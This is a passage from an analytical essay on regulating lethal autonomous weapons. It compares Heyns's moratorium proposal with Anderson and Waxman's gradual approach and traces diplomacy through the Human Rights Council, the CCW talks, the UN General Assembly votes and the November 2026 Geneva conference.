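### What the two sides agreed on

Despite these disagreements, much of Heyns's advice to governments was similar to that in the Hoover paper. He asked them to make sure that robotic weapons comply with the law "at all stages of development", to be as open as possible about their reviews and to exchange best practices. Like Anderson and Waxman, he wanted them to disclose the metrics they use to test robotic systems. Both sides also rejected waiting for the technology to arrive before writing rules.

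Anderson and Waxman, unlike Heyns, wanted governments to keep developing the weapons and to write the rules as they learned more. Heyns's moratorium would have stopped testing, which would have made careful legal review harder because military lawyers need test results to decide where a weapon is safe to use. An exception for supervised tests away from civilians would have improved his proposal.

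The two approaches also differed on who bore the burden of proof. Heyns put it on those who wanted to deploy the weapons. Under the gradual approach, a weapon is permitted if it passes the same kind of legal review as any other weapon, and people who want to prohibit it must justify giving up its possible benefits. Developers must still provide evidence for the review, but they only have to convince their own government.

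### Problems with the alternative

The plan depends on governments sharing information that they have good reasons to keep secret. Anderson and Waxman admitted that their proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties". An enemy who knew the radius in the earlier example could protect a missile launcher by keeping a prisoner beside it. Governments could avoid this danger by telling the public only about their review procedures, but outsiders would then have to trust that the tests were good. Governments might show the results to allies but would not show them to rivals, whose cooperation matters most for preventing an arms race.

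Governments would also be judging their own weapons, though Anderson and Waxman reported that Pentagon lawyers had rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, more recently, some cyber weapons. Their source was interviews they had conducted themselves, which readers can't easily check. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, international law did not require the United States to conduct reviews early in a weapon's development, because it had not joined Additional Protocol I. The United States did so as a matter of policy, which a later administration could change. Schmitt and Thurnher also doubted that reviews would impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class.

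Even honest reviewers might not know how to test these weapons. Anderson and colleagues cited a 2014 Red Cross expert meeting that found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. They wanted engineers to turn legal requirements into measurable standards of reliability, but no one had yet invented tests for the hardest cases.

If states wait until their practices have converged before writing an agreement, companies and armies may already have invested heavily in designs that the agreement ought to forbid. National reviews could prevent some of this investment, but only in countries that take them seriously.

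The plan would do even less against a government that ignores the law. Anderson and Waxman imagined someone in China or Russia selling a robot that ignores civilians, which would already be illegal to use in a crowded city. Shared standards might embarrass the seller and discourage some buyers, and export controls might stop companies in participating countries from selling similar robots, but neither would stop a manufacturer whose government stayed out of the agreement. Other states could still build defenses, including autonomous ones, but the civilians in that city would have little protection.

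## What states and the two sides did after 2013

### The Human Rights Council debate

Two dozen states commented on Heyns's report when he presented it to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Wareham transcribed their statements as delivered. Sierra Leone endorsed the moratorium, in almost exactly Heyns's words, and his plan for a High Level Panel. Cuba supported the moratorium in its spoken remarks but didn't mention it in its written statement. The Cuban delegate also asked what could be done about states "bent on using these weapons" if a moratorium never came about.

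Pakistan thought Heyns had asked for too little. It wanted states to "move beyond national moratoria" and consider a ban on use, like the one on blinding lasers. Its delegate argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a technology once it is in use. Speaking for the 56 states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, Pakistan also asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be enough.

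Britain considered existing law sufficient and had "no plans to call for or to support an international ban". The British advocacy group Article 36 reported in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) that Britain also rejected a moratorium and that the European Union called existing law sufficient. In the transcript, however, Britain does not mention a moratorium, and the EU says only that humanitarian law governs the weapons, without saying whether that law is sufficient.

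The American delegate praised Directive 3000.09 as "prudent, flexible, and responsible" and took no position on the moratorium. He also told the Council that some existing weapons met the definition in Heyns's report. He cited the Aegis and Patriot missile defenses, which the United States had operated for decades and which could attack incoming missiles and aircraft under human supervision. Anderson and Waxman interpreted the definition the same way. Under that interpretation, a moratorium on Heyns's terms might have covered weapons the United States already relied on.

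Germany picked out three of Heyns's recommendations as worth considering: a commitment to obey international law, more openness about new weapons, and an exchange of best practices. Anderson and Waxman could have accepted all three. China wanted further study.

The debate only loosely fits their prediction about who would join a moratorium. The two governments that clearly endorsed one were not leading developers of military robots, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed it. But most of the other states that spoke didn't endorse it either, so the split was not simply between developers and everyone else. Israel and South Korea, whose weapons Heyns had listed, gave no opinion.

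France, a major arms producer, does not fit the prediction well. Its delegate said it did not possess and did not intend to acquire "robotized weapons systems with the capacity to fire independently". This was less than Heyns wanted, because a statement of intent is easy to revise and this one did not mention testing. Still, France volunteered it without waiting for other countries to do the same.

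Anderson and Waxman's objection to the forum had much more support. The United States, Britain, France, Austria and the EU doubted that the Council was the right body. France preferred the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because it would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military expertise. The United States wanted a forum that focused on humanitarian law and included states that had such weapons or were considering them. Other governments were happy for human rights officials to take part. Switzerland supported the High Level Panel, and Brazil wanted both a panel and talks in the CCW.

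The debate could not test the prediction that the worst states would cheat, because no government had yet promised to suspend anything. Friendly statements were also a poor guide to later behavior. Russia's delegate warned that these machines could undermine the legal system's ability to "maintain minimal legal order", but thirteen years later Russia did more than any other state to keep binding rules off the agenda.

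### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to take up the subject. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Heyns called the decision "an important and serious step forward" in his next annual report, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots excerpted in *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). But he wanted the Human Rights Council to stay involved, partly because experience with drones suggested that states might use autonomous weapons outside recognized armed conflicts. His only recommendation on the subject that year concerned the Council's role, and he did not renew his call for a moratorium.

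At the end of 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Its instructions have changed slowly:

| Year | What the CCW parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2016 | set up the expert group |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
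| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2021 wording, quoted in the GGE on LAWS (2022) report, disappointed campaigners who had hoped for treaty negotiations. The 2023 wording was more specific, but the group had to work "without prejudging" the instrument's nature, so it could draft rules without anyone agreeing to make them binding.

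The talks produced something close to the minimum that Anderson and Waxman had wanted from an international agreement. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and restated the duty to review new ones. The principles are not binding and added little to existing law.

The experts spent the next mandate on a draft they called the rolling text. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the definition Heyns used in 2013. After two more rounds of revision, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

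The consensus was limited. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. A state could therefore accept the text while believing, as Anderson and Waxman did, that existing law was enough.

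The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted stricter rules. For the last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These rules would prohibit a robot that targets individual soldiers but could allow one that destroys a tank with soldiers inside. This distinction is practical, but it only partly answers Heyns's moral question.

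### Large majorities in New York

The UN General Assembly works by majority vote, so no state can veto its resolutions, but those on autonomous weapons are not binding. It adopted the first in 2023. Its 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to all states, including those outside the CCW. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved that resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

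Support has barely changed since. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee approved another resolution in October 2026, with 163 states in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

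Fewer states supported treaty negotiations than voted for the resolution. The peace group WILPF reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 parties among them.

These majorities also favored a different measure from the national moratoria Heyns had put first. Later diplomacy was mostly about an international framework, and no government appears to have declared a national moratorium on his terms, though states could have done so without waiting for Russia or the United States. This suggests that the many states asking for a treaty saw little point in holding back alone, or had no such programs to suspend.

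### The November 2026 conference

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

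The proposal at the start of the week was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, though about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), a journalist who favors a treaty, recounts how the wording weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday, a new draft described a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.

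Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions overnight. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

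The final agreement provides for two more years of talks on an instrument that may or may not be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of discussion. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the agreement was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. If they do, they could escape the veto, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s, but the leading developers would probably not join any resulting treaty.

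The conference is good evidence for Anderson and Waxman's view that major developers would resist international limits, although the dispute was about a treaty, not a moratorium. It reflects less well on their choice of forum. They wanted the states that build the weapons to have a large say, and in the CCW those states had a veto. After thirteen years the result was an agreement to keep talking, which closely resembles what Heyns had warned about, that controls would come late and be blocked.

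### National rules and weapons in use

Anderson and Waxman had expected much of the progress to come from national policy, and in the United States some of it did. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, although Human Rights Watch had feared the policy might lapse. The new version kept the requirement for human judgment and the rule that senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

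This is durable self-regulation, but a weapon that passes the reviews can still go into service.

The United States also tried to spread its standards. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. They agreed, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, test their systems thoroughly and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are very close to what Anderson and Waxman had recommended. But the declaration is not binding and has no inspectors. Russia and China did not join, so it did little to reassure the states that most feared Russian and Chinese weapons.

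Meanwhile, armies were using more autonomy in combat, though it is hard to say how much. Deen described a "growing deployment of autonomous weapons", particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, but did not show that those drones chose their own targets. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already using weapons that could select and attack targets without human involvement.

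The war in Ukraine shows why such reports are hard to assess. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio signals, and both have used drones that keep following a target after the operator loses contact. Under the usual definition, such a drone is not fully autonomous if the operator chose the target, but it probably is if its software can switch to a different vehicle when the first one disappears behind a building. Someone examining the wreckage might not be able to tell which kind it was.

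This closely resembles the last stage of Anderson and Waxman's scouting robot example. As they predicted, autonomy arrived in small steps, for reasons that seemed sensible to the people fighting. Heyns was also right that gradual development would make it harder to pause and set rules.

### What Heyns and Anderson argued later

Heyns moved closer to the campaign for a ban. In 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the UN expert on freedom of assembly, published recommendations on policing protests, which said that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Heyns had proposed only a temporary pause in 2013. The new recommendation also concerned policing, where Anderson and Waxman's reliance on the law of armed conflict was weakest.

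In his academic work from the same period, Heyns developed the moral objection into an argument about dignity. He thought that a machine which kills according to its programming treats its target as an object, because no human considers at that moment whether to use force against that person. He accepted some autonomy, such as a computer that helps a person to aim or to identify a threat, provided that the person kept meaningful control over the use of force.

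Anyone who makes the dignity argument has to explain why older weapons are acceptable, since an artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider the individuals inside it either. Heyns could answer that someone has at least decided to attack that trench at that time, whereas an autonomous weapon may find a target its commander never knew about. The difference is real but one of degree, because a commander who sends a weapon against a particular tank column for ten minutes has decided nearly as much as the artillery crew. The dignity argument is much stronger against a weapon that searches a wide area for days. Heyns died in 2021, before the expert group began drafting elements of an instrument.

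Anderson changed his position less. In a 2016 article, he asked why there was such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons but not cyber weapons. The question is a good challenge to campaigners, since governments were already using cyber weapons. But Heyns's case for acting early suggests a reply, because it is a reason to hurry to regulate weapons that governments do not have yet.

In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman still favored gradual regulation. They accepted the CCW as a forum, but this conceded little. In 2013 they had objected mainly to UN human rights officials, and the CCW's consensus rule gave a veto to the states developing these weapons, which they most wanted to include.
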